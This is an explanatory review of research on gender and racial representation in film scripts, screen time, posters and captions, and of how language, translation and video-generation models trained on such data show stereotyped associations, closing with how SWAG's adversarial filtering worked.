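Scripts often leave a character's race open until casting, so Ramakrishna and colleagues matched their 945 scripts to cast lists and used the actors' race instead. For well-known actors, they relied on a website of user-submitted information about celebrities' ethnicity. For nearly 2,000 others, two Mechanical Turk workers chose a category, and the researchers settled the disagreements, which affected about one actor in five. About 83% of the actors were white, 7% Black, 6% mixed, 2% Latino, 0.9% East Asian, 0.5% South Asian and 0.2% (15 people) Native American.

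Characters' language differed by race on four of nine measures. Black characters swore more than white characters. Latino and mixed-race characters used more sexual words than at least one other group, and East Asian characters used fewer religious words than white, Black or mixed-race characters. The first two results resemble familiar stereotypes, but the counts do not show whether a screenwriter wrote the lines with the character's race in mind or casting determined it later.

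Characters' positions in the story also differed by race. Ramakrishna and colleagues drew a network for each film, connecting two characters if one speaks right after the other. Latino characters had fewer connections than white and South Asian characters. Native American characters had fewer connections than white, Black and mixed-race characters, and were also less important as links between other characters.

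The researchers did not test race and gender together because some groups had so few actors. For example, none of the Pacific Islander actors were women. The results for women therefore describe mostly white women, and the results for most minorities can't show whether men and women in the same group are treated differently. SNLI had a similar problem with racial terms that were too rare to analyze.

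### Biased statements in dialogue

Counting and word lists can miss an insult that uses ordinary words. For the *Hollywood Identity Bias Dataset* (2022), Singh, Roy and colleagues had two annotators with expertise in American history, culture and politics read 35 scripts line by line. Three experts then checked every label. Of the 49,117 sentences, 1,181 (2.4%) were labeled as biased. Race is the largest category with 443 labels, followed by occupation with 314 and gender with 174.

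Singh and colleagues define bias broadly enough to include prejudice in favor of someone, so the 2.4% is not a rate of racist or sexist remarks. In one film, a man tells a woman that she would make a great queen if she were less stubborn, and she replies that she would make a great one because she is stubborn. Both lines count as bias about an occupation. The line "2008 and its happened", about the election of Barack Obama, counts as racial bias.

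The annotators agreed fairly well on whether a sentence was biased (a kappa of 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). They agreed less on race (0.61), gender (0.54) and whether a sentence was stereotyped (0.44). Singh and colleagues also told them to label bias only if it appeared in the dialogue, so a film could give every cleaning job to Latina women without adding to the total.

Films rarely need to state a view about women to show them in minor or passive roles. This may be why gender is a fairly small category here, despite clear gender differences in who appears and who acts. Removing every sentence marked as biased would cut less than 3% of the text and leave those differences in place.

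### Faces on screen

Researchers can also study films directly rather than through scripts. Few American researchers had done this on a large scale because a 1998 copyright law prohibited them from breaking the digital locks on DVDs, according to UC Berkeley's press release *With the help of AI, UC Berkeley researchers confirm Hollywood is getting more diverse* (2024). The US Copyright Office approved an exemption in 2021.

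Bamman, Samberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring diversity in Hollywood through the large-scale computational analysis of film*, used the exemption to copy 2,307 films: the top 50 at the US box office each year from 1980 to 2022, plus award nominees. Face recognition software identified each actor and measured how long they were on screen. The researchers took gender from Wikidata, an open database, and asked people how they perceived each actor's race, rather than having the software judge either. These methods avoid guessing from names. Asking about perceived race also suits a study of what audiences see, although a viewer's perception may differ from an actor's own identity.

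Women made up a steady 25% of the people on screen from 1980 to 2010, and their share rose to about 40% in 2022. Black, Latino, East Asian and South Asian actors also became more visible after 2010. This increase occurred within individual films, not only through a few films with entirely non-white casts. But every group except white men had a smaller share of leading roles than of other roles. Black actors also appeared less in award-nominated films than in popular ones, mainly because of films from before 2010.

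The earlier *Computational appraisal of gender representativeness in popular movies* (Mazières, Menezes and Roth, 2020) used automatic face and gender detection. It likewise found that women were strongly underrepresented, although their representation improved over more than three decades.

### Jobs, posters and positions in the story

Ibrahim and colleagues examined whether portrayals have changed along with the numbers. Many minor characters have no name in the credits, only an occupation such as "nurse". Among these characters, women were overrepresented in healthcare, cleaning and education, and men in construction, transportation and protective services such as the police. Hispanic actors were overrepresented in cleaning and food preparation, Black actors in the military and construction, and Asian actors in computing and mathematics.

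The same occupations were unbalanced by gender before and after 2000, and their ranking by degree of imbalance barely changed (a correlation of 0.96). The average imbalance shrank, however, from 23.3 to 17.5 percentage points. Ibrahim and colleagues also describe the racial pattern as remarkably stable, but the evidence is weaker because the correlation was only 0.45 and they had to infer race from names.

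Film posters changed even less. GPT-4 classified the people on 11,951 posters, and in an average decade men were 92% of those in dominant poses and women were 99% of those in sensual ones, with no significant trend since the 1950s. Three people checked samples of 200 images, and the model's labels for how the posters portrayed people were 88% accurate. Still, a model that has learned stereotypes might describe a man as "commanding" and a woman in the same pose as "alluring", which would exaggerate the difference. Posters are also advertisements, so they are only indirect evidence about the films.

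Ibrahim and colleagues had data on which characters appear in each scene of 3,265 films. In films with a male star, actresses had a larger proportion of their scene connections with the star than other actors did. They found no such difference in films with a female star. Women were about as likely as men to have top billing, given their share of the cast, and more likely to be billed second to eleventh. Men more often had small roles further down the list. White actors had more central positions than expected, and actors from the other racial groups had less central ones.

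These results are relevant to datasets made from short clips. A clip usually shows a few people in one scene, so a collection of clips could contain many women and still show them mostly in scenes with the male lead.

### Race in audio descriptions

The text studies so far use scripts, while SWAG's film questions come from audio descriptions. Describers know what the actors look like but have little time to mention it. The SWAG question from *Unbreakable*, for example, does not give the woman's race.

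Whether audio describers mention a character's race affects what researchers can learn from the descriptions. Van Miltenburg found that people who captioned Flickr photos named race more often for Black babies than for white ones. If audio describers do the same, a search for racial terms will underestimate the share of white characters. If describers leave out everyone's race, the search will find almost nothing, whoever is in the cast. A better test would be to match the characters to the cast list and compare how often describers mention race for each group.

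Descriptions that omit race still leave some trace of it in the data. If Latino actors often play cleaners, the descriptions still mention the cleaners, but a model can no longer connect the job with the group. Omitting race would therefore limit some stereotyped associations in the text, but researchers could not measure the skew in casting from the text alone.

### A comparison with Indian film

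Racial categories designed for American films can miss important differences in films from other countries. *Gender bias, social bias, and representation* (Khadilkar, KhudaBukhsh and Mitchell, 2021) compares seven decades of films from Hollywood and Bollywood, India's Hindi-language film industry, using the subtitles of 100 films per decade. It measures how closely words are associated and uses language models to fill in blanks in sentences.

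They found more gender bias in action films than in romantic ones, and more in popular Bollywood films than in critically acclaimed films from around the world. They also found a preference for fair skin in Bollywood. A count like Ramakrishna and colleagues' would not show a skew between darker-skinned and lighter-skinned Bollywood actors, because nearly all of them would be in the category "South Asian". To measure that skew, researchers would have to label skin tone, as Zhao and colleagues did for the people in COCO photos.

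The comparison uses subtitles, so its results on gender are about how characters talk about women, not how many women appear or how much they speak.

### Recent films and older datasets

Women's share of film differs less between studies than the variety of methods might suggest, except on the newest measure.

| Source | Films | What the researchers counted | Women's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schofield and Mehr | 617 scripts | Characters | 33.1% |
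| Sap and colleagues | 772 scripts | Characters | 34.6% |
| Ramakrishna and colleagues | 945 scripts | Characters | 29.1% |
| USC Annenberg | Top 100 films of 2007 | Speaking characters | 30% |
| USC Annenberg | Top 100 films of 2019 | Speaking characters | 34% |
| Bamman and colleagues | Popular and award-nominated films, 1980–2010 | Presence on screen | 25% |
| Bamman and colleagues | Popular and award-nominated films, 2022 | Presence on screen | About 40% |

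In USC Annenberg's count for 2023, women again had a little under a third of speaking roles (LAist, 2024). This does not necessarily contradict Bamman and colleagues' figure of 40% of screen time for 2022, because women can have a third of the roles and a larger share of screen time if men play most of the minor characters. That explanation fits Ibrahim and colleagues' findings on billing. A count of characters may therefore have missed some of the improvement since 2010.

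The University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) reports each year on who works in Hollywood films. According to UCLA Newsroom's *Diversity takes a step back in theatrical films*, diversity in theatrical films fell back to 2019 levels after three years of gains. For 2023, UCLA (2024) then reported record shares of people of color among both lead actors and all actors in theatrical films. In the latest count, for 2024, people of color lost ground in every main job that UCLA's *Hollywood Diversity Report 2025* (2025) examined for theatrical films, but gained in every one it examined for streaming films. People of color were 44.3% of the US population that year.

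Luna (2026), in *Hollywood's top films were less diverse in 2025*, reports that both racial and gender diversity fell again in 2025 across 109 leading theatrical films, with the sharpest drop among women in lead roles. By June 2026, press coverage listed by UCLA reported that diversity had declined in streaming films too.

Ibrahim and colleagues found that the white share of film roles has fallen more slowly than the white share of the US population. Casts have therefore become more diverse in recent decades, but white actors have become more overrepresented relative to the population.

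Datasets lag behind such changes. The film captions in SWAG come from a collection released in 2016, so they cannot reflect later changes in film. Schofield and Mehr's corpus dates from 2012 or earlier. That may be why they found no trend in the share of women, since Bamman and colleagues found hardly any change on screen before 2010 either.

Adding new films changes an old collection slowly. If 90% of a collection comes from years when women were 25% of the people on screen, and 10% from a year when they were 40%, the average is 26.5%. *Scene-level movie data from Amazon X-Ray in the US market* points out that many available scripts are early drafts, which is a further disadvantage of using scripts. Ramakrishna and colleagues found characters whose names, and sometimes gender, had changed during production.

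Using only recent films would reduce some of this bias, but the choice of year would matter because films from 2025 were less diverse than those from 2023. It would probably reduce representation skew more than stereotyped associations, because women's presence on screen rose considerably between 2010 and 2022, while the jobs that films give to women and men have become only somewhat less unequal since 2000.

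## What models learn from film data and from elicited sentences

Women have about a third of the roles in film scripts, and SNLI's workers wrote about gossip after reading captions about women. Neither fact proves that a model trained on this material will treat men and women differently. A model may not learn a rare pattern, or may already have learned the same stereotype from other text. To find out what a dataset adds, researchers have to compare models trained with and without it, and few have done so.

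### BERT trained on film subtitles

BERT is a model that learns by predicting hidden words in sentences. Bertsch and colleagues continued its training on the film subtitles in OpenSubtitles and called the result FilmBERT. They also trained 11 more copies of BERT, each on the subtitles from one decade, from the 1910s to the 2010s. Two kinds of test on these models gave opposite impressions of what models learn from films.

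The more informative one measures which ideas a model places close together. BERT turns every sentence into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and sentences that it treats as similar get similar numbers. May, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders*, used this to build the sentence embedding association test. They put names and other words into sentences with almost no content, such as "This is Katie." and "Adam is here.", and measured how close each sentence is to two sets of attribute sentences, for example about careers ($A$) and about family ($B$):

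$$s(w, A, B) = \operatorname{mean}_{a \in A} \cos(w, a) - \operatorname{mean}_{b \in B} \cos(w, b)$$

Here $\cos$ is the cosine similarity of two embeddings, which is 1 if they point in the same direction. The effect size is the average of $s$ for the sentences about men minus the average for those about women, divided by the standard deviation $\sigma$ of $s$ across both groups:

$$d = \frac{\bar{s}_{\text{men}} - \bar{s}_{\text{women}}}{\sigma}$$

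Suppose that sentences about men are closer to careers than to family by 0.06 on average, sentences about women by 0.02, and the standard deviation is 0.05. The effect size is 0.04/0.05, or 0.8. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium, and 0.8 is large. To test for significance, May and colleagues shuffle the sentences between the two groups many times and count how often the difference is at least as large in the expected direction.

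### Gender stereotypes by decade

Six of the tests that Bertsch and colleagues ran concern gender stereotypes about careers and academic subjects, with men and women represented by either first names or terms such as "man" and "she". The table gives the effect sizes for some of the decades. A positive number means that the model associates men with careers, math or science, and women with family or the arts.

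| Test | 1910s | 1920s | 1930s | 1960s | 2000s | 2010s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Career or family, terms | 0.53 | 0.84 | −0.05 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.53 |
| Career or family, names | 0.67 | 0.28 | 0.00 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.10 |
| Math or arts, terms | 0.07 | 0.63 | −1.10 | 0.13 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Math or arts, names | 0.43 | 0.53 | −0.21 | 0.34 | −0.60 | 0.08 |
| Science or arts, terms | 0.46 | 0.81 | −0.73 | 0.27 | −0.23 | −0.23 |
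| Science or arts, names | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.08 | 0.41 | −0.65 | 0.05 |

The 1910s and 1920s models each have a significant stereotyped association on five of the six tests. Later models have fewer, and the effects are mostly weaker. The link between female names and family lasts longest and is still present in the 2000s model, with an effect size of 0.57. Bertsch and colleagues also found slightly more evidence after 1950 of a "double bind", in which competent professional women seem less likeable. They suggest that more women had jobs by then, in films and outside them.

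Bertsch and colleagues interpret the overall pattern as reflecting society, in which jobs and school subjects have become less tied to gender. That fits the contrast between the 1920s and the 2010s but not the sudden change around 1930. The average of the six effect sizes fell from 0.59 in the 1920s to −0.34 in the 1930s, and society's views of women and mathematics did not reverse in ten years. Bertsch and colleagues suggest two explanations from film history. Sound films replaced silent ones, which brought much more dialogue, and in 1930 Hollywood adopted the Hays Code, a set of moral rules that discouraged films from raising social questions, such as whether women should work outside the home.

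The reversals in the table suggest a third explanation, that the test is noisy. In the 1930s model, math is much closer to women than to men, and the 2000s model has the same reversal for names in both math and science. No obvious feature of films from those decades would cause this. A control test also suggests noise. Nearly all the models place musical instruments closer than weapons to pleasant words, as people do, but the 1980s model shows no significant difference.

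### Racial stereotypes and missing words

The trend for race is the opposite. Bertsch and colleagues tested for the stereotype of the "angry black woman" by comparing names such as Latoya and Emily with adjectives such as "loud" and "calm". They found no sign of it in the original BERT, but some evidence of it in the models for the 1960s, 1970s, 1990s and 2000s. Evidence of racial bias in general also increased after the 1960s, although most of the effects were smaller in the 1990s and 2000s.

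Bertsch and colleagues strongly warn against concluding from this result that films from the 1930s were less racist than films from the 1970s. They think it more likely that older films used slurs where later films used terms such as "African American", so models trained on those older films learned nothing about the words in the test. The names in the test are probably a problem too, since few characters in the 1930s would have been called Lakisha or Shanice. Later films also include more stories about racism, and a model that predicts hidden words cannot distinguish a film that condemns a prejudice from one that endorses it.

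A low score can mean either that the films do not contain the stereotype or that they rarely mention the group in the words the test uses. SNLI's rarer racial terms pose the same problem.

### Why the sentiment test moved the other way

The second kind of test asked BERT and FilmBERT to complete sentences such as "the lesbian person in a wheelchair feels ...". Bertsch and colleagues put each predicted word into a sentence about "the person", without the identity terms, and used a program to rate how positive it was on a scale from −1 to 1. They expected FilmBERT's completions to be more negative than BERT's when the sentence mentioned gender, but they were more positive:

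| Identity terms in the sentence | Sentences | BERT | FilmBERT | Significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | −0.0027 | 0.0043 | No |
| Disability | 168 | −0.0006 | −0.0003 | No |
| Gender | 238 | −0.0021 | 0.0006 | Yes |
| Disability and gender | 2,856 | −0.0020 | −0.00001 | Yes |

An optimistic interpretation is that training on film data reduced the prejudice in BERT's predictions. For the sentence about the woman in a wheelchair, BERT's predictions included "isolated", "helpless" and "powerless". FilmBERT's included "right", "good" and "great", but also "dangerous" and "suspicious".

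The numbers do not support the optimistic reading. The differences are only two or three thousandths of a point on a two-point scale, and they are statistically significant mainly because there are so many sentences. The largest rise is in sentences that mention no group, but there are only 14 of these, so the rise could be chance. If ratings rose just as much without identity terms, films did not specifically change how BERT rates sentences about women or disabled people.

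FilmBERT's other predictions also seem to reflect common patterns in dialogue more than views about the people described. For "the asexual person with dyslexia leads ...", it predicted "us", "today", "mr" and "me". Since film characters seldom use identity terms, Bertsch and colleagues suggest that the model may have partly lost the meanings of these terms, so they influenced its predictions less. If so, film data would make the model look less biased on this test by making it less able to produce text about the people these terms describe.

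### How much of the bias came from films

The association tests are therefore the main evidence that films add gender bias to a model, but this evidence has several weaknesses. Bertsch and colleagues report the tests only for the decade models, not for the FilmBERT trained on the whole collection, so their claim that film data increases BERT's gender bias depends mostly on comparing the early-decade models with the original BERT.

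That baseline is doubtful. Bertsch and colleagues state, citing May and colleagues, that the original BERT has no significant association on any of the six gender tests. But May and colleagues tested a larger version of BERT, and they report a p-value of 0.00001 on the math and arts test, the smallest their procedure can produce. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Contextual Word Embeddings* (2024) also reports significant bias in the original BERT on most tests of this family. If BERT already had these associations, film dialogue may not have added them.

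Another problem is that the 1910s and 1920s models probably had far less text to learn from than the others, because silent films kept their title cards short. Bertsch and colleagues give no word counts by decade. Training ran for up to 25 passes through the data. A model may pick up the peculiarities of a few films if it trains on them many times, or it may see so little text that it keeps most of BERT's original associations. Either effect could explain why the two earliest models differ from the rest, even if the way films talked about women did not change. Training each model on the same number of words, with several random samples, would help rule out these explanations.

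With six tests on each of 11 models and a threshold of 0.05, chance alone should produce about three significant associations. Two neighboring decades each had five out of six, which together is more than that, although the tests share many of their words and so are not independent.

The test is also unreliable. It gave different results for math and science, though May and colleagues expected similar ones because both comparisons contrast a technical subject with the arts. For BERT, the p-value was 0.00001 for math and 0.14 for science, while for GPT, another early language model, it was 0.89 for math and 0.0001 for science. They concluded that the test can detect a bias but cannot show that a model has none, and that its findings may not extend beyond the particular words and sentences used.

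Even a reliable association would not show what harm it does. In *Choose Your Lenses*, Orgad and Belinkov (2022) distinguish measures of a model's internal representations from measures of how it performs a task for different groups. The harm is obvious if a system that filters job applications overlooks qualified women more often than qualified men, but the consequences are unclear if female names are closer to "family" in an embedding than male names are. They cite research in which an older version of the association test did not correlate with bias in actual tasks.

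Task-based measures have problems too, because their results can depend on the gender balance of the test set. Orgad and Belinkov tested a model that predicts people's occupations from short biographies. On the original test set, the gender gap in its precision (how often its predictions are right) rose with the share of women in an occupation, with a correlation of 0.71. When they tested the same model on a set with equal numbers of men and women in each occupation, the correlation was −0.89.

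Bertsch and colleagues show that a model's associations vary with the films it trains on, which is good reason to check a model after training it on old dialogue. They did not show that films made BERT more sexist overall, and they did not test it on a practical task. Subtitles differ from the film captions in SWAG, so the result is weak evidence of what a model would learn from descriptions of who does what on screen.

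### Stereotyped inferences in models trained on SNLI

The inference task that uses elicited sentences can also be used to test models for bias. "An accountant ate a bagel" neither implies nor contradicts "A man ate a bagel" or "A woman ate a bagel", so the right answer for either pair is "neutral". In *On Measuring and Mitigating Biased Inferences of Word Embeddings*, Dev, Li and colleagues (2019) filled templates of this kind with 164 occupations, 27 verbs, 184 objects and three pairs of words for men and women, producing about two million sentence pairs that should all be labelled "neutral".

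They then trained models on SNLI and tested them on these pairs. In one example the premise is "The driver owns a cabinet.", and the model gave these probabilities:

| Hypothesis | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The man owns a cabinet. | 0.497 | 0.238 | 0.264 |
| The woman owns a cabinet. | 0.040 | 0.306 | 0.654 |

The two hypotheses differ in one word, so the model must have treated the driver as more likely to be a man. It made other stereotyped errors, predicting with near certainty that a sentence about a nurse entails one about a lady and that a sentence about a mechanic contradicts one about a lady.

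Dev and colleagues compared a model using GloVe, which gives each word one fixed embedding, with models using ELMo and BERT, which adjust each word's embedding to the rest of the sentence. All three labeled only 39% to 40% of the pairs "neutral," although similar models label close to 90% of SNLI's own test pairs correctly.

They ran similar tests for nationality and religion, with premises such as "The evil person crashed a car" and hypotheses in which the person is French or Catholic. The models did better on these, choosing "neutral" for 65% to 78% of the pairs, but some of the errors were strongly biased. The GloVe model gave a 97% probability that a sentence about a dishonest person entails one about a Muslim person. For premises about a rude person and hypotheses about an Iraqi person, its average probability of entailment was 99.3%.

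A model can get a low gender score on this test without any stereotype. If it predicted with equal confidence that the accountant was a man and that the accountant was a woman, it would score zero without favoring either. SNLI may encourage such errors. Its neutral hypotheses usually add a detail to the caption, such as a motive, whereas the hypotheses in the templates only change the word for the person. In SNLI, that kind of change often makes a sentence true ("man" becomes "person") or false ("man" becomes "woman"). A model that has learned this pattern will rarely predict "neutral" for either sex. The different answers for men and women are therefore better evidence of gender bias than the 40% score.

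It is also unclear how much of the bias comes from SNLI. The models use word embeddings that were trained on very large amounts of other text before any training on SNLI. To test the embeddings' influence, Dev and colleagues found the direction in them that separates "he" from "she" and removed it from every word. The share of neutral answers rose from 39% to 52% with GloVe and from 40% to 53% with BERT, so part of the problem came from the embeddings. Dev and colleagues acknowledge that the remaining errors could come from the embeddings or from SNLI's workers.

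In BERT, the removal helped only when applied during both training on SNLI and the test. It left accuracy on SNLI's test set practically unchanged, at 90.2%, so a developer who looks only at that score would have no reason to make or avoid the correction.

### Less stereotyping after training on entailment

Luo and Glass (2023), in *Logic Against Bias*, seem to have found the opposite. They trained BERT and two similar models on MultiNLI, whose hypotheses crowd workers also wrote on request, and concluded that this training significantly reduces bias without any special correction. They attribute the reduction to the task. A model that judges how similar two sentences are will connect "nurse" with "woman" because the words often occur together, while a model that judges entailment can learn that neither follows from the other.

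One of their tests checks whether a model links 65 professions to male or female roles, such as uncle or aunt. If it chooses the male role in a share $g$ of the cases (in percent), its fairness score is:

$$\frac{\min(g,\ 100 - g)}{50}$$

A model that chooses men half the time scores 1 (100%), and one that always chooses the same gender scores zero. A second test checks whether the model identifies an uncle as male and an aunt as female, because a model that had learned nothing about gender would look perfectly fair on the first test. The table shows the results for the versions based on BERT. SimCSE is a method for training models to judge how similar sentences are.

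| Model | Recognizes gender | Fairness on professions |
|---|---|---|
| BERT without further training | 64% | 91% |
| SimCSE, trained without labels | 86% | 69% |
| SimCSE, trained with entailment data | 97% | 31% |
| Entailment model, compared by scores | 100% | 69% |
| Entailment model, compared by labels | 75% | 98% |

The last two rows show the same model measured in two ways. For the first, Luo and Glass compared its numerical scores for the male and female options. For the second, they compared only its labels, which were entailed, neutral or contradictory. If "uncle" gets a slightly higher score than "aunt" but both are labeled neutral, the second method misses the preference, which is still in the model and could affect an application that uses the scores. The other two entailment models did better than BERT's when compared by scores, with 88% and 81%, but they too were more balanced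 when compared by labels.

The third row doesn't fit well with the idea that entailment data makes models fairer. That version of SimCSE also used sentence pairs from inference datasets, yet it was by far the most lopsided. The effect seems to depend on what the model is trained to do with the sentences. Training it to place related sentences close together can strengthen stereotypes, while training it to choose among three labels gives it a neutral option.

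An average near 50% could also result from opposite stereotypes canceling out, for example if a model linked every engineer to men and every nurse to women. Luo and Glass compared one pair of models profession by profession, and the entailment model scored better than SimCSE on every profession except "bartender". Canceling errors are therefore unlikely to explain the whole improvement.

The two studies are compatible because they made different comparisons. Dev and colleagues compared models with an ideal that never guesses a person's gender, and the models fell far short. Luo and Glass compared entailment models mostly with similarity models and found the entailment models more balanced. An entailment model can be more balanced than a similarity model and still predict that a driver is probably a man. The studies also used different datasets, SNLI and MultiNLI, and different sentences.

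Neither one isolates the effect of the stereotypes that crowd workers wrote. That would require training the same model twice, once on SNLI with the stereotyped hypotheses and once without them, and comparing the inferences. SNLI contains stereotypes, and models trained on it make stereotyped inferences, but without such an experiment it is unknown how much the stereotypes in SNLI cause those inferences.

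### Word counts and general defaults

Even when researchers know exactly what data a model was trained on, the counts in that data may not predict how it handles each word. In *Voice, Bias, and Coreference*, Conti, Fucci and colleagues (2025) studied systems that translate spoken English into Spanish, French and Italian. An Italian translation of "I have become a student" needs either the feminine "diventata" or the masculine "diventato", and the English words do not show which is right. The systems were trained on a single public dataset, so the researchers could count how often each form appeared in it.

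Masculine forms made up 68% to 71% of the uses of an average word, depending on the language. When the main system produced a feminine form, it was usually the rarer form of that word in the data. This was true of 173 of its 197 feminine forms in Spanish, 130 of 152 in French and 140 of 152 in Italian, so the system was not simply choosing the more common form of each word.

This result is less surprising because the system's input included the speaker's voice. A system that recognizes a woman's voice and translates correctly has to use many feminine forms that are rare in its data. To test what the system had learned apart from the voice, Conti and colleagues removed cues to the speaker's gender from the audio. The system then favored masculine forms with an average probability of 74% to 81%, more than their share of the data. For "diventato", the preference was 85%, although the masculine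 form made up only 57% of the word's uses. The system had apparently learned a general rule to treat people as male by default, and applied it even to words whose masculine and feminine uses were nearly balanced.

A second type of system had a weaker preference for masculine forms without the audio (63% to 64%), but it made less use of the voice. It got 39% to 50% of the feminine forms right, compared with 77% to 81% for the main system. A system that has learned a stronger bias about language can therefore produce fairer results if it has better information about the person and uses it.

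The study covers older systems and about 300 to 450 words per language, not film. But if film data has the same effect, the shortage of women could lead a model to predict men more often in general, not just in the roles that films usually give to men. Balancing a few stereotyped words, such as "nurse" and "engineer", would then leave much of the bias uncorrected.

### Film subtitles in large language models

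BERT is a small model by current standards, but its results matter more because some developers of large models have also used film data. Nieman Lab's *Thousands of documentaries are fueling AI models* (2025) describes an investigation by The Atlantic, which found dialogue from more than 138,000 films and television episodes in training data for language models. The dialogue came from OpenSubtitles, one of the 22 datasets in The Pile, a popular training collection from 2020. Companies that used the subtitles include Apple, Meta, Nvidia, Salesforce, Anthropic and Bloomberg.

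Nieman Lab found that this material also includes hundreds of documentaries and more than a thousand episodes of news programs and documentary series, dating from 1964 to 2018. They include 111 episodes of the BBC's *Panorama*. Because the collection mixes the words of reporters and interviewees with those of invented characters, figures on who speaks in Hollywood scripts do not apply directly to all of it.

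These models, such as Bloomberg's BloombergGPT, date from around 2023. Most companies no longer publish lists of their training data, so it is harder to establish whether they still train on these subtitles. The effect of the subtitles on such models is also unknown. Bertsch and colleagues gave BERT a final round of training on film dialogue alone, whereas The Pile mixes film dialogue with Wikipedia, patents, Reddit posts and pirated books. Films probably have less influence in such a mixture, and any stereotype they share with the other text could not be traced to one source.

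### Film footage and video generators

Documented training data suggests that models that generate video from a written description, at least those from academic research, learn mostly from sources other than films. *Survey of Video Diffusion Models* (2025) lists the datasets behind many of them. Several, including Make-A-Video and Video-LDM, used WebVid, a collection of stock footage, and others used short clips of human actions or images from the web. The survey gives no dataset for some models. *VEAT Quantifies Implicit Associations in Text-to-Video Generator Sora* (Sun, Saxon and colleagues, 2026) points out that outside researchers have no access to the training data of Sora, OpenAI's generator, so it is unclear how much film that data contains.

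Researchers have nevertheless measured clear biases in Sora's videos. In *Gender Bias in Text-to-Video Generation Models*, Nadeem, Sohail and colleagues (2025) found significant gender bias both with stereotyped prompts and with prompts that did not mention gender. Sun and colleagues generated 3,660 five-second videos and adapted the association test to them. Most of the videos of people show a single face on a gray background. The researchers used CLIP, which matches images with text, to turn 20 frames of each video into embeddings, then averaged these and compared the averages.

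Across 17 occupations, the more men actually work in a job, the more strongly Sora's videos of it resembled videos of men (a correlation of 0.93). The equivalent correlation for white people was 0.83. Sora's videos thus reflect real differences between jobs, but the correlations don't show whether the videos exaggerate them. Human raters saw men in more than 27 of the 30 videos for each of three jobs, including doctor, but the association test found only small to medium effects for these jobs. Sun and colleagues think work clothes distorted the test's results, so the embeddings can understate a bias that is obvious to a viewer.

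The videos of white people were also closer to videos of pleasant things than the videos of Black people were, with an effect size of 1.13. The gap was larger among men (1.41), while the difference between white and Black women was small and not significant. Some of the difference may come from CLIP, the measuring tool, rather than from Sora, because CLIP has racial associations of its own. Sun and colleagues tested the pleasantness measure on videos of ten general subjects and found a correlation of 0.91 with people's ratings of images of the same subjects, but the measure could still be biased about race.

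Instructions to avoid bias moved Sora's videos toward women and Black people in every occupation, whichever way the videos had leaned before. This made the videos of white- and male-dominated jobs more balanced, but strengthened the association of janitors and postal workers with Black people, and of nurses with women.

*Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation* (2026) suggests that storytelling can make bias worse. It compares photos, storyboards and comics generated from descriptions of people in a situation. With English prompts, four recent commercial models gave biased results in 17% to 25% of photos, 29% to 42% of storyboards and 39% to 45% of comics. Two openly available models stayed below 10% in every format. Bias may increase because a story requires the model to assign actions to characters, much as SNLI's workers had to invent a detail when writing a sentence that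 might be true.

None of these studies traces the bias to film. Sun and colleagues attribute it to the vast amount of internet data used to train such models, but could not test this without access to Sora's own data. *FAIRT2V* (2026) instead identifies the text pathway, through which the written prompt guides generation, as the primary source of demographic bias. Most video generators start from random noise and remove it in many steps, each guided by an embedding of the prompt. *FAIRT2V* finds that, across 16 occupations, these embeddings lean toward men or women even when the prompts contain no gendered words, and that the lean matches the gender shifts in the videos.

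If that is right, a generator could show mostly male doctors even if its training footage were balanced, because the component that processes the prompt had learned to associate doctors with men elsewhere. A match between prompts and videos does not prove this, however, because text and footage may contain the same stereotypes. The clearest way to measure film's contribution would be to train one generator with film clips and another without them, using the same text component in both.

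## Adversarial filtering and its effect on demographic bias

Zellers and colleagues designed SWAG so that models could not find the right answers from wording alone. They also expected the design to reduce some social bias, but they did not measure gender or race in the finished questions. How far their expectation holds depends on which parts of a question adversarial filtering changes.

### Where the right and wrong endings came from

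In most SWAG questions, the right ending comes from the real next caption of a film or YouTube video, and the wrong ones come from a pool of 1,023 endings generated by an LSTM, an older type of language model that processes a sentence one word at a time. Zellers and colleagues trained five copies of the model on books and captions, leaving out a different fifth of the captions each time, so that no copy generated endings for captions it was trained on.

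The wrong endings tended to stay on topic but often made little physical sense. In one question, a woman sits at a piano on stage. In the right ending she "nervously sets her fingers on the keys", and in one wrong ending she "sits on a bench as her sister plays with the doll".

### The filtering loop

Wrong endings picked at random from the 1,023 would have made SWAG too easy, since simple classifiers could recognize many of them as machine-written. Adversarial filtering replaces these with endings that are harder to recognize. Each question has nine wrong endings at a time, and each round has four steps:

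1. Split the questions at random into a training part (80%) and a test part (20%).
2. Train a classifier on the training part to tell real endings from machine-written ones.
3. For each question in the test part, find the "easy" wrong endings, which the classifier rates below the real one.
4. Replace two of them with unused endings that the classifier rates higher than the ones they replace.

The next round starts with a new random split and a newly trained classifier. The loop stops when the classifier's accuracy no longer falls.

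The classifier combines four smaller models, which use different clues to style:

- The first uses the lengths of the context and the ending, and how predictable a language model finds them.
- The second averages the embeddings of the words in the second sentence, ignoring their order.
- The third looks for patterns in short runs of two to five words.
- The fourth processes the second sentence in order but keeps only the 100 most common words, replacing the others with their parts of speech.

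To save computing time, Zellers and colleagues used only the first model for the first 100 rounds. The other three models correctly classified the endings that the first one misclassified, so accuracy fell from about 60% to close to chance only after the researchers added those three.

Mechanical Turk workers then rated the real ending and five of the machine-written ones, and chose the best two. This check was necessary because workers considered a third of the machine-written endings likely. If the real ending was among a worker's top two, which happened 73.7% of the time, it became the right answer. Otherwise it was not used.

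SWAG's workers did not write any stereotypes, but they could select for them at this step. After the first 1,000 questions, a single worker judged each question. If a film showed a woman doing something that the worker thought women seldom do, the worker might have ranked that ending low and so removed it from the dataset. Zellers and colleagues do not report whether the check changed how the correct answers portray women or men.

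### Artifacts that survived the filter

FastText, the simple classifier that scored 67% on SNLI without the premises, got only 29.0% on SWAG, where guessing gets 25%. The endings still contained clues that stronger models could use. A neural network using ELMo word embeddings got about 43% from the endings alone, compared with 59.2% for the best model given the whole question and 88% for a group of five workers. Zellers and colleagues acknowledged that subtle artifacts probably remained, since their classifiers used only stylistic features and focused on the second sentence.

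BERT then came close to human accuracy on SWAG. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) investigated why in *HellaSwag*. BERT scored 86.7% with complete questions and 74.8% with only the endings. When the words in each ending were also shuffled, it scored 60.4%, which was still higher than the best ELMo model's score with complete questions.

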